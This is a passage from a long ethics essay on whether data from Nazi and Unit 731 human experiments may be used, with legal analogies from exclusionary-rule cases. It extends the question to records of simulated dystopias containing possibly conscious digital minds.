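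Dachau was one of many sites. *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism* (Weindling, von Villiez and colleagues, 2016) lists 15,754 confirmed victims of Nazi research and another 12,005 possible ones. Of the confirmed victims, 383 died from the experimental procedures, and another 781 died or were murdered afterwards. Researchers also used the bodies of 2,956 people, many of whom the Nazis had killed in psychiatric hospitals or executed. Most victims survived, often with severe injuries, so many of them could later say what they thought about the use of the results.

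### From a captured report to survival suits

Alexander found the Dachau records among papers that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had hidden in a cave. His report reached American scientists soon after the war. In his first verdict, quoted in NOVA's *Holocaust on Trial*, he said that the doctors had observed accurately and that American sea rescue services should immediately adopt rapid warming in hot water. He later concluded that the results were unreliable. Andrew Ivy, who assessed the experiments for the Nuremberg trials, also gave conflicting verdicts. He wrote that they had added nothing significant to medical knowledge, but said in a 1954 letter that they had produced some very worthwhile results.

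Researchers cited the data in work on how the body regulates its temperature. Heart surgeons in the 1950s were also interested, because they had no safe heart-lung machine and hoped that cooling a patient would give them more time to operate. In *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments*, Cohen observes that many such citations did not mention how the doctors had obtained the data. Readers could therefore rely on the results without knowing there was anything to object to.

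John Hayward, a biologist in Canada who tested cold-water survival suits, used the Dachau data openly. He could not cool volunteers to the point of near death, so he used the Dachau cooling curve to estimate how long the suits would keep someone alive. Those estimates could help rescuers judge whether a missing sailor might still be living. He disliked relying on the data but told the journalist Kristine Moe that "there is no other and will be no other in an ethical world."

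The prisoners were starving and had little fat to keep them warm, so they probably cooled faster than a healthy sailor would. Hayward trusted the curve because it had roughly the same shape as curves from milder cooling. The comparison was a reasonable check on the upper part of the curve, but he needed the lower part, where people begin to die.

### Pozos and Berger

Pozos had the same gap in his own research at the University of Minnesota. He had put hundreds of volunteers into ice water but never let their temperature fall below 35°C. The Los Angeles Times' *Can Evil Beget Good?* recounts that Alexander's report horrified him but also seemed to offer answers he could not get anywhere else. In 1988 he wanted to republish the data with his own assessment, but Arnold Relman, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, refused. Pozos then turned to Caplan, and they organised a conference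 in Minnesota in 1989 where survivors, doctors, ethicists and religious authorities debated the question.

A year later the surgeon Robert Berger (1990), a Holocaust survivor, reported in *Nazi Science* that the experiments had critical shortcomings in scientific content and credibility. He concluded that the data "cannot advance science or save human lives" (quoted in *Dr. Robert Berger, who discredited Nazi medical experiments, dies at 86*, The Times of Israel).

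According to Cohen, Rascher told Himmler that the prisoners had taken between 53 and 100 minutes to die, but Alexander found times between 80 minutes and five or six hours in Rascher's own laboratory notes. A rescue service that trusted the official figures might stop searching after two hours for someone who could have lived for another three. Rascher may have changed his findings because Himmler was pressing him for results.

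The experiments also failed to show how much water temperature affects the rate of heat loss, which rescuers need to know. The doctors found no significant difference in how fast prisoners lost heat in water of 2°C and water of 12°C, apparently because the prisoners varied so much. This makes the study a poor guide to survival at sea.

Pozos disagrees with Berger. He argues that Holzlöhner and Finke were trained scientists, that Holzlöhner was the report's main author, and that it is unfair to judge research from 1942 by later standards. He adds that the German military must have considered the data valid, since it needed them for the war. This last argument is weak because armies often act on bad information. A better argument is that later researchers confirmed some of the findings in ethical experiments. In 1994, for example, a team cooled volunteers slightly and found, as Rascher had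 reported, that lying against another person is an ineffective way to warm up.

Such confirmations make the tainted data less necessary, because researchers can cite the studies on volunteers instead. Findings about people close to death are harder to verify, since researchers cannot test them on volunteers. Accidents provide a partial check. American scientists compared the Dachau curves with records of their own pilots who had been in cold water, and the parts from prisoners who survived matched. But the comparison could not verify the parts from prisoners who died, which were the data nobody could get ethically.

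Even publishing the data to show that they were worthless was controversial. *Nazi science* (1991), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, complained that the journal had published the very data it wanted to ban. Forbidding all use creates a real difficulty, because nobody can find errors in data without examining them. Someone who objects to citing the data in a treatment guideline can still accept citing them in an audit.

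Pozos eventually decided against using the data, although he never accepted that they were worthless. He concluded that using them as a scientific benchmark would treat the victims as physiological specimens and reinforce the Nazi belief that some lives are worth less than others, an objection that does not depend on the errors Berger found.

### Phosgene

In March 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency had to decide whether to use data from Nazi experiments for a regulation on phosgene, a poison gas from the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics and pesticides. A draft study of the gas included the data. Shabecoff (1988), in *Head of E.P.A. Bars Nazi Data In Study on Gas*, reported that 22 employees, many of them scientists, wrote to the agency's head, Lee Thomas, to object, and that he barred the data from the study. According to Sholiton, in *Scientists Debate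 The Use Of Tainted Data From The Nazis*, the draft had described the victims only as "prisoners of war", and the scientists learned who they were by tracing the source.

The Nazi doctor Bickenbach exposed 52 French prisoners to phosgene gas near Strasbourg, and four of them died. His report did not give their sex or weight, or explain how he had measured the fluid in their lungs. Todd Thorslund, whose consulting firm had prepared the draft, told critics that these gaps did not matter much. He argued that the amount of phosgene in the air was more important than a person's weight, and that the prisoners' poor health made them a suitable model for the most vulnerable people living near a factory.

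Thomas thought the agency could get similar information from animal experiments and from workers who had breathed the gas by accident. Cohen criticises his decision because people living near the factories would bear the risk if that other evidence was not good enough. But Cohen says it was unclear whether the prisoners' data would have changed the estimate of the danger. If the safety limit would have been the same either way, the data had no value for the decision. The agency could have compared the two estimates to find out, but that would have meant using the data.

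Others objected to the ban on principle. According to a letter in The Scientist, Alan Nixon argued that the data might save lives and asked whether moral yardsticks should decide which scientific information people accept. Thomas did not have to answer that question in general, because he believed he had alternatives. He asked a committee of senior scientists to draw up a policy for later cases.

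### Immunity for Unit 731

American officials had made a different choice forty years earlier. Unit 731, a secret Japanese army unit in occupied Manchuria, infected prisoners with plague, anthrax and other diseases and dissected some of them alive. Historians commonly estimate that it killed at least 3,000 people in its laboratories, and many more died when the army spread disease in Chinese towns.

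After the war, the United States wanted to use the unit's results in its own biological weapons programme and keep them from the Soviet Union. It gave the unit's commander, Shirō Ishii, and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in return for their records. In December 1947 Edwin Hill, an American scientist who had interviewed some of them, reported that the information had cost 250,000 yen, far less than the research itself. He added that American laboratories could not have obtained it because of scruples about human experiments.

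Like Hayward, Hill valued the data because nobody could decently produce them again. But Hayward gave the experimenters nothing in return, while the American government protected the Japanese experimenters from trial. It also helped to hide their crimes, so the victims' families got neither justice nor an acknowledgement of what had happened. When the Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen for biological warfare in 1949, Western officials dismissed the trial as propaganda.

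In the Dachau case, Alexander's report served as evidence against the perpetrators, and the prosecution made the data public. The Unit 731 agreement shows that the way people acquire old data can be a serious new wrong, whatever they later do with the data. Caplan argues that the usual excuses, war and national security, do not justify using information from immoral research. He notes that German doctors defended themselves at Nuremberg by appealing to the needs of the war.

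### Pernkopf's atlas

Doctors still use one product of Nazi medicine, an anatomical atlas by Eduard Pernkopf. Pernkopf was a committed Nazi who ran the anatomy institute at the University of Vienna. In 1998 a university inquiry found that the institute had received at least 1,377 bodies of executed people during the Nazi period, and many of the atlas's paintings probably show them. The atlas is out of print, but some surgeons think no other atlas shows the small nerves as well.

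The American surgeon Susan Mackinnon consulted the atlas before operating on a patient with unbearable nerve pain. Schweikart and Chaet (2021), in *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions*, report that the patient was free of pain for the first time in years. Mackinnon's use of the atlas led to a wider discussion, in which Joseph Polak, a rabbi and Holocaust survivor, concluded that surgeons may use it to help patients, provided that everyone involved knows what the pictures are and where they came from. Others have proposed that libraries keep the atlas with an account of its history.

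Surgeons can check the atlas's paintings against any human body, so there is little doubt about their accuracy. People who object to using the atlas therefore have to rely on moral arguments alone.

### Arguments for using the data

The most common argument for using the data is that they could save lives. In *Indignity of Nazi data*, Farahani and Janhonen (2024) give the utilitarian version, which is that nobody can undo the harm, and discarding a finding that would help patients adds a second loss. Cohen compares the data to a heart that a doctor has wrongly cut out of a living donor. He thinks surgeons must transplant the heart if another patient will die without it, but he admits that tainted data are less certain than the heart to save anyone.

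The comparison also leaves out incentives. A hospital that always accepted such hearts would give doctors a reason to cut out more of them, so even a utilitarian has to consider the effects of a general policy. Some researchers now declare that they have not benefited from this kind of wrong. *Screening for alveolar echinococcosis in household members of affected patients*, a 2026 paper on a parasitic disease, states that none of its samples came from executed prisoners or prisoners of conscience.

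Defenders also say that data are morally neutral, since a temperature reading is true or false whoever took it. Farahani and Janhonen reply that critics object to what people do with the data. Cohen makes a similar reply by imagining someone who washes with soap made from murdered prisoners. Historians reject the story that the Nazis mass-produced such soap, but the example does not depend on it. The soap cleans well and using it hurts nobody, yet most people would think there was something wrong with the bather. But the bather could easily buy other soap, so the example is a stronger argument against careless use than against use in an emergency.

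Other people feel that discarding the results would waste the victims' sacrifice. The word "sacrifice" is misleading because people normally choose to make one. Farahani and Janhonen object that the argument measures the victims' worth by their usefulness as research subjects, much as the Nazis did. Immanuel Jakobovits, then the chief rabbi of Britain and the Commonwealth, said that using the data would give no meaning to the deaths and would further dishonour the dead. But some survivors accepted the use of the data if it would clearly and significantly benefit humanity, according to the ethicist Stephen Post, cited in *The 'Ethical' COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* (Giubilini, Minerva and colleagues, 2021).

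### Complicity and encouragement

Post thought the experiments were so appalling that using their results is wrong unless someone can give a strong reason for it. One explanation is that users become complicit, meaning that they share in the blame for a wrong someone else committed. Someone who reads a table in 1988 could hardly have contributed to a murder in 1942, but people can also become complicit by praising a wrong or failing to condemn it. A scientist who cites Rascher as though he were any other researcher comes close to doing both.

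Catholic ethics distinguishes between degrees of cooperation with evil. In 2020 the Vatican allowed Catholics who had no alternative to take COVID-19 vaccines developed with cells from a fetus aborted decades earlier. Its reason was that the people taking the vaccine were so remote from the abortion. Farahani and Janhonen apply the distinction to the Nazi data, and think that a patient who benefits from a treatment based on the data has not actively cooperated with the experimenters, but that a researcher who knowingly chooses to use the data probably has.

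Giubilini and colleagues go further than the Vatican, arguing that using the results of past unethical research is acceptable and even required when the benefits are large enough. Openly condemning the experiments answers the charge that a user of the data approves of them. But the user can still be accused of hypocrisy, a charge Cohen takes seriously, for benefiting from a crime they condemn.

Complicity is clearer when people benefit from a crime while it is still happening. *The rise of informed consent and retreat from dependence upon unclaimed bodies*, a 2025 review of consent in anatomy, says that anatomists who benefited from a ready supply of Nazi victims' bodies were morally complicit in mass murder. They provided a use for the bodies while the killing continued, whereas Mackinnon was looking at pictures decades after it had ended.

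A different objection is that using the data encourages future abuse. Marcia Angell, an editor at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, made this argument in an editorial that accompanied Berger's article. She thought that journals should refuse to publish unethical research even when it is scientifically sound. Publication is one of a researcher's main rewards, so the prospect of losing it gives researchers a reason to treat people properly. The Harvard doctor Henry Beecher had compared such a rule to the way courts exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally.

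Cohen replies that the Nazi doctors are dead or too old to practise, and that nobody can deter researchers whom a government pays or orders to do the work. Rascher's career suggests that this reply goes too far. He worked for the SS, but he also applied for academic posts at several universities and killed people for his thesis. If he had expected every university to refuse such a thesis, he would have had less reason to kill them. Himmler would still have wanted the results for the air force. Refusing to publish therefore probably deters ambitious scientists better than it deters governments, which can use data without publishing it.

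### Does bad ethics make bad science?

People who want to avoid the moral question often say that the data are useless. Relman thought the experiments violated human standards so grossly that nobody should trust them. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, who sat on a committee that reviewed research on human subjects, found that ethical studies also tended to be sound. There is good reason to expect a connection, since terrified, starving people do not react like healthy ones, and scientists who work in secret for a violent patron have more to fear from disappointing him than from honest critics.

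But the link between cruelty and bad data is not reliable enough to settle individual cases. *Is it ethical to use data from Nazi medical experiments?* points out that poor design and analysis make data bad, and a cruel scientist can avoid both. Weindling and colleagues treat the Nazi experiments as part of mainstream German medicine because leading research institutions supported them. Caplan thinks that expert scientists ran the Dachau hypothermia experiments to get valid data, whereas incompetent sadists ran some of the others. Historians are still assessing individual projects. In *Before thalidomide*, Frank, Groß and Biermanns (2026) conclude that Heinrich Mückter, who later helped develop thalidomide, carried out vaccine experiments in occupied Kraków that were unethical and methodologically questionable.

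The ethicist Tom Murray gave another reason not to assume the data are worthless. He suggested that scientists take comfort in denying that any of the research was valid, because they can then believe that people like them would never mistreat subjects. If he is right, calling the experiments "pseudoscience" may make doctors less alert to abuses by competent colleagues.

### Who speaks for the victims?

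Survivors have disagreed about the data since at least the 1980s. Susan Vigorito was three when she and her twin sister arrived at Auschwitz, where Josef Mengele experimented on them both and her sister died. She found the word "data" sterile and said that she was the real data. Pozos reports that many relatives of Dachau prisoners see continuing to use the data as support for Nazi ideas, but a small number of survivors think it is permissible.

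The philosopher Carol Quinn tries to explain how using the data could harm people whom the Nazis had already wronged. Farahani and Janhonen contrast her view with Kant's, which holds that nobody can take away a person's dignity. Quinn thinks Kant's view doesn't account for what survivors say happened to them. She connects dignity with control over one's own life, which the experimenters took away. She thinks victims or their families should control the data, which can restore some of the victims' dignity even after they die. Using the data without permission repeats part of the original wrong by again deciding for them.

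Quinn's proposal gives survivors more than a symbolic role, but it is hard to apply when nobody knows who the victims were. Weindling and colleagues could not establish the nationality of more than a third of the confirmed victims (6,054 of 15,754). Many left no family. Even when the victims are known, a single table may combine measurements from people who would have disagreed about its use. Requiring everyone's permission would in practice forbid most use, while a majority vote would override some of the people Quinn wants to protect.

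Farahani and Janhonen propose that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, set up an institute to keep a register of unethical but scientifically valuable data. Researchers who wanted to use the data would apply to a board of ethicists, doctors, biomedical specialists and victims' representatives. The board would approve only research that addresses a serious disease and is expected to bring a minimum benefit, measured in quality-adjusted life years, where one year of full health counts as 1.

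Suppose a finding would give each of 50 patients ten more years at a quality of life of 0.8. The benefit would be 50 × 10 × 0.8, or 400 quality-adjusted life years. If the data have only a one-in-four chance of being sound, the expected benefit falls to 100, before subtracting any harm from a treatment based on false results. The board would therefore have to judge how reliable the data are before it could tell whether they passed the threshold.

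Farahani and Janhonen also want users to mark the data as unethical, leave out the original researchers' names, and contribute time or money to public education. Leaving out the names denies the perpetrators credit but could make it harder for readers to learn who was responsible. Jay Katz, a Yale professor who wrote about medical ethics, instead proposed republishing the experiments in full so that nobody could deny them, and then never using them as science.

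### What the rules have in common

NOVA quotes two conditions that Moe proposed in 1984: the data must be clearly valid, and there must be no alternative source. The American Medical Association's stricter guidance says that tainted data "should virtually never be published", but Schweikart and Chaet explain that it allows rare exceptions. The table compares these rules with the other proposals.

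| Proposal | When people may use the data | What users must do |
|---|---|---|
| Moe, 1984 | The data are clearly valid and there is no other source | Acknowledge the horror of the experiments |
| Caplan's earlier view | There is no other way to save lives or to prevent disability or intense suffering | Condemn how the experimenters got the data |
| American Medical Association | Rigorous analysis has validated the data, no others exist, and people would certainly die without them | Disclose and describe the wrong, give compelling reasons, and pay respect to the victims |
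| Polak, on Pernkopf's atlas | It helps a surgeon to treat a patient | Tell everyone involved where the pictures came from |
| Farahani and Janhonen | A board approves the use for a serious disease | Mark the data, omit the researchers' names, and support education |

Nearly everyone who would permit some use prefers an ethical source if there is one, and agrees that users should disclose where the data came from and condemn how the researchers obtained them. Many opponents of use accept disclosure and condemnation too, since they want people to remember the experiments, and hardly anyone wants to destroy the records.

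They disagree about how large the benefit must be. Mackinnon's patient was in terrible pain but not dying, so a strict reading of the American Medical Association's exception would not cover her. Caplan's earlier view would. They also disagree about whether survivors should have a veto and whether any benefit is large enough.

Caplan recalled in 2021 that thirty years earlier he had made the case for using such data to save lives. He now stressed a different problem, that tainted information becomes part of ordinary medical knowledge without anyone noticing. Once a textbook recommends a hot bath for hypothermia, few readers will ask how anyone first tested it. He therefore wants doctors to teach the history and to choose their words carefully when they cite such work. This approach has the advantage of covering information people already use, which no board can now withdraw.

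### Permission to use is not permission to repeat

The Nuremberg Code is the set of ten principles that the judges laid out at the trial of the Nazi doctors. Under the second, an experiment should produce useful results for society that researchers cannot get by any other method. Ghooi (2011) argues in *The Nuremberg Code* that six of the ten principles came from guidelines Germany had adopted in 1931, so the doctors at Dachau were working in a country that already had such rules.

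The second principle is only one of the Code's conditions, so unique results don't make a harmful experiment permissible. The first principle still requires voluntary consent. The Code also requires researchers to avoid unnecessary suffering and forbids experiments that they have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, except perhaps when doctors experiment on themselves. The Dachau experiments would have violated the Code even if every result had been accurate and impossible to get elsewhere.

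The lack of another source can therefore be a reason to use data that already exist, but it cannot make up for the absence of consent when the data would have to be created. None of the proposals in the table allows anyone to create new victims to fill a gap in the old data, so drafters who wanted to simulate a second dystopia could not cite them as a precedent.

The people who most wanted the Dachau data also accepted this. Hayward used the cooling curve because he would not extend it with his own experiments, and Pozos kept his volunteers above 35°C. Even Claus Schilling, whose malaria experiments at Dachau had 1,091 confirmed victims, asked at his trial only to continue his research on volunteers.

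## May the records of a simulated dystopia be used once they exist?

Suppose the drafters decide against simulating a dystopia but obtain a record of one anyway. From it they learn that their emergency clause would let an interior minister postpone elections indefinitely, and that one extra sentence would prevent this. Hardly anyone has written about what they should do with such a record, so any answer has to be inferred from the dispute over tainted data and from the treatment of illegally obtained evidence, which courts have argued about for over a century. The answer depends heavily on how the record came to exist.

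### Four histories of the same record

If a hostile government ran the simulated police state to learn how to keep one going, and a defector brought out the archive, the drafters would have neither caused nor encouraged the suffering. A promise to ignore the archive would not have protected anyone in the simulation, because the government wanted the results for itself. If the finding is valid and has no other source, people who would permit some use of the Dachau data should probably permit this use too, provided that the drafters disclose where the finding came from and condemn how it was obtained.

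Courts have treated evidence from foreign wrongdoers in different ways. Under the exclusionary rule, American courts generally refuse evidence that police obtained by violating someone's constitutional rights. But Alexi's *What is the test for admissible evidence in a federal court* quotes an opinion in *Stonehill v. United States* (1969), where the majority admitted evidence seized by foreign officials because the constitutional limits on searches did not apply to them. In 2005 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, barred evidence obtained by torture, even torture by foreign agents. Yet one of the judges, Lord Nicholls, thought it would be "ludicrous" for police to ignore the location of a ticking bomb because someone had learned it through torture. He distinguished between acting on information to save lives and using it in a trial. Using a simulation's records to repair a dangerous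 clause is more like the first.

Juan Méndez, then the UN's special rapporteur on torture, rejected this distinction in a 2014 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He argued that governments create a market for such information when their security services accept it, even if it never reaches a court. His objection is weak when the records are a single archive from a regime that has since fallen. It is much stronger if the hostile government is still running dystopias and the defector brings new records every year, because the drafters are then creating demand for more simulations and should stop accepting the records.

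The drafters would be more closely connected to the wrong if their own institute had run the dystopia forty years ago, under directors who are now dead. The present staff hurt no one, but they inherited the institute's money and reputation, and they control its archive. They owe the victims a public account, compensation and any rescue that is still possible, and should provide these before using the finding. They also have more reason to worry about encouraging future abuse, because if they profit from what former directors did, they can expect their successors to profit from whatever they do now.

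The drafters could also have run the dystopia themselves on a model they believed contained no one conscious, and learned years later that they were wrong. Refusing to use the results cannot deter an honest mistake, but it can deter carelessness. Researchers who know they will lose their results if the inhabitants turn out to be conscious have a reason to investigate before they start. A sensible rule would therefore depend on what the drafters ought to have known. Méndez applies a similar test to governments, which he considers complicit if they should have known of a risk of torture and took no reasonable steps to prevent it. Drafters who tested carefully and stopped at the first serious doubt have some claim to use the finding, while those who avoided testing have none. In both cases someone else should decide, because people who have caused great suffering by accident will badly want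 to believe that some good came of it.

Finally, the drafters may have wanted the simulation to be run without being blamed for it. One of them mentions to a contractor in a country with no rules on digital minds that it would be useful to know how the clause fails. Nobody signs anything, but eight months later the contractor offers the drafters a finished record.

American courts took almost fifty years to close a similar loophole, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Elkins v. United States* (1960). From 1914, federal prosecutors could not use evidence that federal agents had seized illegally, but they could use evidence that state police had seized illegally and handed over "on a silver platter". The Court later excluded evidence from joint searches by state and federal officers, and then evidence that state police had seized solely for the federal government. In *Elkins* it abandoned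 the silver platter doctrine altogether, partly because the doctrine tacitly encouraged state police to break the law. The Court also observed that it makes no difference to the victim whether a state or a federal officer violated his rights.

*Elkins* quotes an earlier opinion by the judge Benjamin Cardozo, who thought that courts should look at the purpose of an illegal search rather than who employed the searcher. On that principle, the contractor's run counts as the drafters' own, and they should lose all use of it, as they would if they had run it on their own computers. If the flaw is too dangerous to leave unfixed, other people should take over the project and remove everyone who hinted at the commission.

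A hint is hard to prove. The Lords disagreed about a similar problem with foreign evidence. The majority would exclude it only if it had more likely than not been obtained by torture. Lord Bingham would exclude it whenever there was a real risk that it had been, since "the foreign torturer does not boast of his trade." His test suits simulations better, because a contractor whose model contains nobody can let an independent inspector examine the program. Drafters should therefore refuse a record if its seller refuses an inspection.

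### Checking the record hurts people again

Nobody can ethically repeat the Dachau experiments, and Farahani and Janhonen give this as a reason to doubt the experiments' results. A simulation is easier to check, because a computer given the same program, starting state and random numbers should produce the same society again, down to each arrest. If someone had altered the recorded times of death, as Rascher may have done at Dachau, a rerun would expose the fraud.

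But an exact rerun shows only that the record is genuine, since it repeats any mistake in the design. It also hurts everyone in the simulation again. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. Kent has doubts about duplicate lives, but they are a poor reason to put someone through a labour camp a second time.

Spot checks would cause less suffering. Suppose the record covers 100,000 people for 50 years, or 18,250 days, and includes a saved state for every morning. Inspectors choose 300 days at random, rerun them and compare the results with the record. If a forger altered 1% of the days, the chance of finding at least one altered day is about 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. The inspectors repeat only 1.6% of the run, but that is still about 82,000 person-years of simulated life. They would also probably miss a forger who changed a single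 crucial day.

Cryptographers have developed a less harmful method, in which a computer produces a short proof that it carried out a calculation correctly. Others can check the proof without repeating the calculation. Producing such a proof for a large program takes a lot of computation, and someone who wanted one after the run had ended might have to run the whole dystopia again.

### Why the first run matters more

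Rewarding the first run of a simulated dystopia could attract far more imitators than rewarding a medical experiment would, because copying a simulation requires only a file and a computer, whereas copying the Dachau experiments would have required prisoners and a camp. An imitator can also change a few settings and claim a new discovery.

The case of He Jiankui, who announced the first babies with edited genomes in 2018, shows how rewards can encourage an ambitious scientist. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes how he received generous public funding and promoted a gene-sequencing machine on state television. *People's Daily Online* first celebrated the babies as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the story after an international outcry. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison, but until then he had good reason to expect praise. Many other scientists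 had known what he planned to do.

People who use the record of a dystopia should therefore give its makers no prizes, jobs or scientific credit. They should also publish the finding without the program that produced it. The drafters' colleagues abroad need to know that the emergency clause is dangerous, which they can learn without a copy of the program that simulates the police state.

### Asking the people inside

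Nobody can ask the men who died in the tank at Dachau what should happen to the measurements, but the inhabitants of a simulation may still exist as saved states that a computer can restart. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the full final state of the most advanced AI systems, so that people can later revive them and improve their lives, and suggest that about 0.1% of the budget might be reasonable to spend on storage. If the makers of a dystopia had done this, Carol Quinn's proposal that victims should control the data would become practical. The drafters could wake a woman from the labour camp, give her a decent home, tell her what had happened and ask whether they may use the record.

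She would depend on the drafters for everything, including the electricity that keeps her running. They should therefore give her safety and compensation before they ask, and let her keep both whatever her answer is. She also needs time and an adviser who does not work for them. A woman who has just left a police state may agree because she has learned never to refuse an official.

The drafters could instead ask an earlier version of her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could approve or veto later changes to it. A copy from before the coup has not learned to obey, but she has not been in the camp either, so she would be giving permission to use someone else's story. Waking both versions would also leave two people with a claim to the same home and family.

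Waking someone to ask for her consent is itself done without her consent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that others could easily resurrect digital people from saved copies, and considers a right to leave permanently and a ban on reloading copies that objected. Suppose the woman begged in the camp never to wake again. She may have meant only that she could not bear another day there, and might welcome a good life, but the drafters cannot find out without waking her.

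Other inhabitants will have died before the run ended. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), which discusses digital duplicates in Holocaust testimony, asks whether next of kin may consent on behalf of the dead, and whether anyone can withdraw consent they have given. A duplicate built from a dead woman's diaries could answer the drafters, but only by predicting what she would have said. A state saved on the morning of her death would have a much better claim to be the woman herself.

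The inhabitants may also disagree about whether to consent. If 99% of 100,000 inhabitants agree, 1,000 refuse. The drafters can remove the diaries of those who refuse, but they cannot remove one person's contribution to the finding that the minister postponed the elections. The people who suffered most may also be the most likely to refuse, and the remaining diaries would then make the society look better than it was.

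One compromise is to let each person decide about her own words and let the inhabitants vote on findings about the whole society. The vote would still override some of the people Quinn wants to protect, though they could argue their case first. Before the vote, the drafters should warn everyone that they can withdraw a diary later but can't take back a published finding.

### When the record contains people

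The archive of a simulated dystopia may hold people as well as information. A table of monthly arrests is information, but the saved state of an inhabitant may be a person who would continue from where she stopped if a computer loaded it. Archivists would have to separate the two before treating the archive like any other collection.

Copying the table is harmless, but copying the woman may harm her. Bostrom and Shulman say that software piracy involving digital minds can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. A historian who copied the whole archive to read at home could be taking 100,000 people without their permission, and anyone who stole the disk could put them back in the camp.

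The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that deleting an emulated mind seems at worst like property damage if other copies exist, since someone can restore it. Deleting the last copy would then matter most. Two archives might each delete their copy, believing the other has kept one, so they would need a shared register. A proposal on LessWrong would have an AI store every possible person it computes instead of discarding them. Those people could still be rescued, but someone would have to guard them from thieves for as long as the archive lasts.

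Archivists could save space by keeping only the program, the starting state and the random numbers, and recomputing the rest when needed. Bostrom and Shulman accept this kind of storage for AI systems when saving every final state costs too much. It would be a terrible way to store a dystopia, because the only way to bring a victim back would be to put her through the whole simulation again.

### Would they have found it anyway?

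Courts that exclude illegally obtained evidence give up something true and useful, so judges have had to justify doing so. In *Elkins*, the Supreme Court said that the exclusionary rule prevents violations by removing the incentive to commit them. It admitted that no statistics showed the rule worked, and doubted that anyone could ever collect conclusive ones. It also argued, apart from deterrence, that courts should not become accomplices in breaking the law. *Elkins* quotes the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who objected that courts let one guilty man go in order to teach another, the policeman, to behave. Refusing to use a dystopia's record has a worse version of this fault, because it might harm future citizens who have done nothing wrong.

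In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court limited the rule against using illegally obtained evidence. A ten-year-old girl had disappeared in Iowa in 1968. Police told the suspect's lawyer they would not question the suspect during a long drive, but a detective got him talking, and he led them to her body. About 200 volunteers had been searching for her, and one team was two and a half miles away. According to testimony, they would have needed another three to five hours to reach the body. The Court admitted the evidence because the searchers would inevitably have found her. It reasoned that excluding evidence should leave the police neither better nor worse off than if they had obeyed the law.

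The same reasoning supports an older exception for evidence with an independent source. The Supreme Court first adopted it in 1920, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Independent Source Exception to the Exclusionary Rule* (2017). This exception would work well for simulations. If researchers who have never seen the record find the same flaw with a simple model, the drafters can rely on their work. The researchers must not receive hints, because knowing which clause to examine makes a flaw much easier to find.

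Inevitable discovery is a more dangerous excuse. The Court thought it would rarely tempt the police, because an officer can seldom predict whether a lawful search would succeed. But if a victimless project were already under way, the drafters might be able to estimate when it would finish, run the dystopia to get the answer sooner, and then say they would have found it anyway. *Inevitable discovery exception primary evidence and emasculation* makes the related complaint that the exception could let American police avoid the need for a search warrant.

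MSU Libraries' *Exclusionary Rule* explains that prosecutors only have to show that the evidence would more likely than not have been discovered lawfully, though two dissenting judges wanted clear and convincing evidence. The drafters should meet the stricter standard, because a forecast about years of research is much less certain than one about a few hours of searching. If victimless research would have taken another six years, they should also have to wait six years, which would put them in the position they would otherwise have occupied.

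### A promise never to look

The drafters and their neighbours could promise, before any such record exists, never to use one. Whether this deters anyone from running a simulation depends on how reliable the promise seems. Let C be the cost of a run, p the probability that someone will use the results, and B the gain to the person who ran it if they do. A person who cares only about gain will go ahead if pB is greater than C. If a run costs $1 million and the gain is $1 billion, the promise deters that person only if p is below 0.1%, and hardly any political promise is that reliable.

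Punishment would help much more. If the person also faces a 50% chance of a $1 billion fine, the expected cost rises to $501 million, and the threat works even if there is a 50% chance that someone will use the results. But neither the promise nor the fine is likely to stop a hostile government that wants the results for itself and that the courts can't punish.

The promise would also be hard to keep. Before a run, it requires giving up little and may prevent suffering. Afterwards, the suffering has already happened, and the drafters could protect billions of people by reading one page. The exclusionary rule has been similarly hard to keep, although following it requires a much smaller sacrifice. In *Elkins*, the U.S. Supreme Court counted one state that excluded illegally seized evidence before 1914 and 26 that did so, at least in part, by 1960. But by the early 1980s, according to Justia's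 *Narrowing Application of the Exclusionary Rule*, a majority of the Court's justices wanted to abolish the rule or sharply limit it.

Technology might make the promise more credible. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce permanent agreements. A treaty bot could hold the only key to captured records and refuse to give it to anyone. But it would also refuse when a record was the only way to avert a disaster. Bostrom and Shulman also warn against making too many permanent choices early. Drafters who already worry about a constitution that nobody can amend should hesitate to add another permanent rule.

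A narrower promise would be easier to keep. It would bar anyone who ran a harmful simulation, paid for it or hinted that they wanted it from ever benefiting, but let other people use the record if they had no other source and the surviving victims agreed. This ban would have to hold even if every inhabitant forgave the makers, because a designer could design them to forgive.

This promise would remove the rewards that attract ambitious scientists and contractors. It would not stop a drafter who was willing to go to prison to save her country from tyranny, because she would expect others to use what she had found. To deter her, everyone would have to refuse to use the record, even if that put the whole country at risk.
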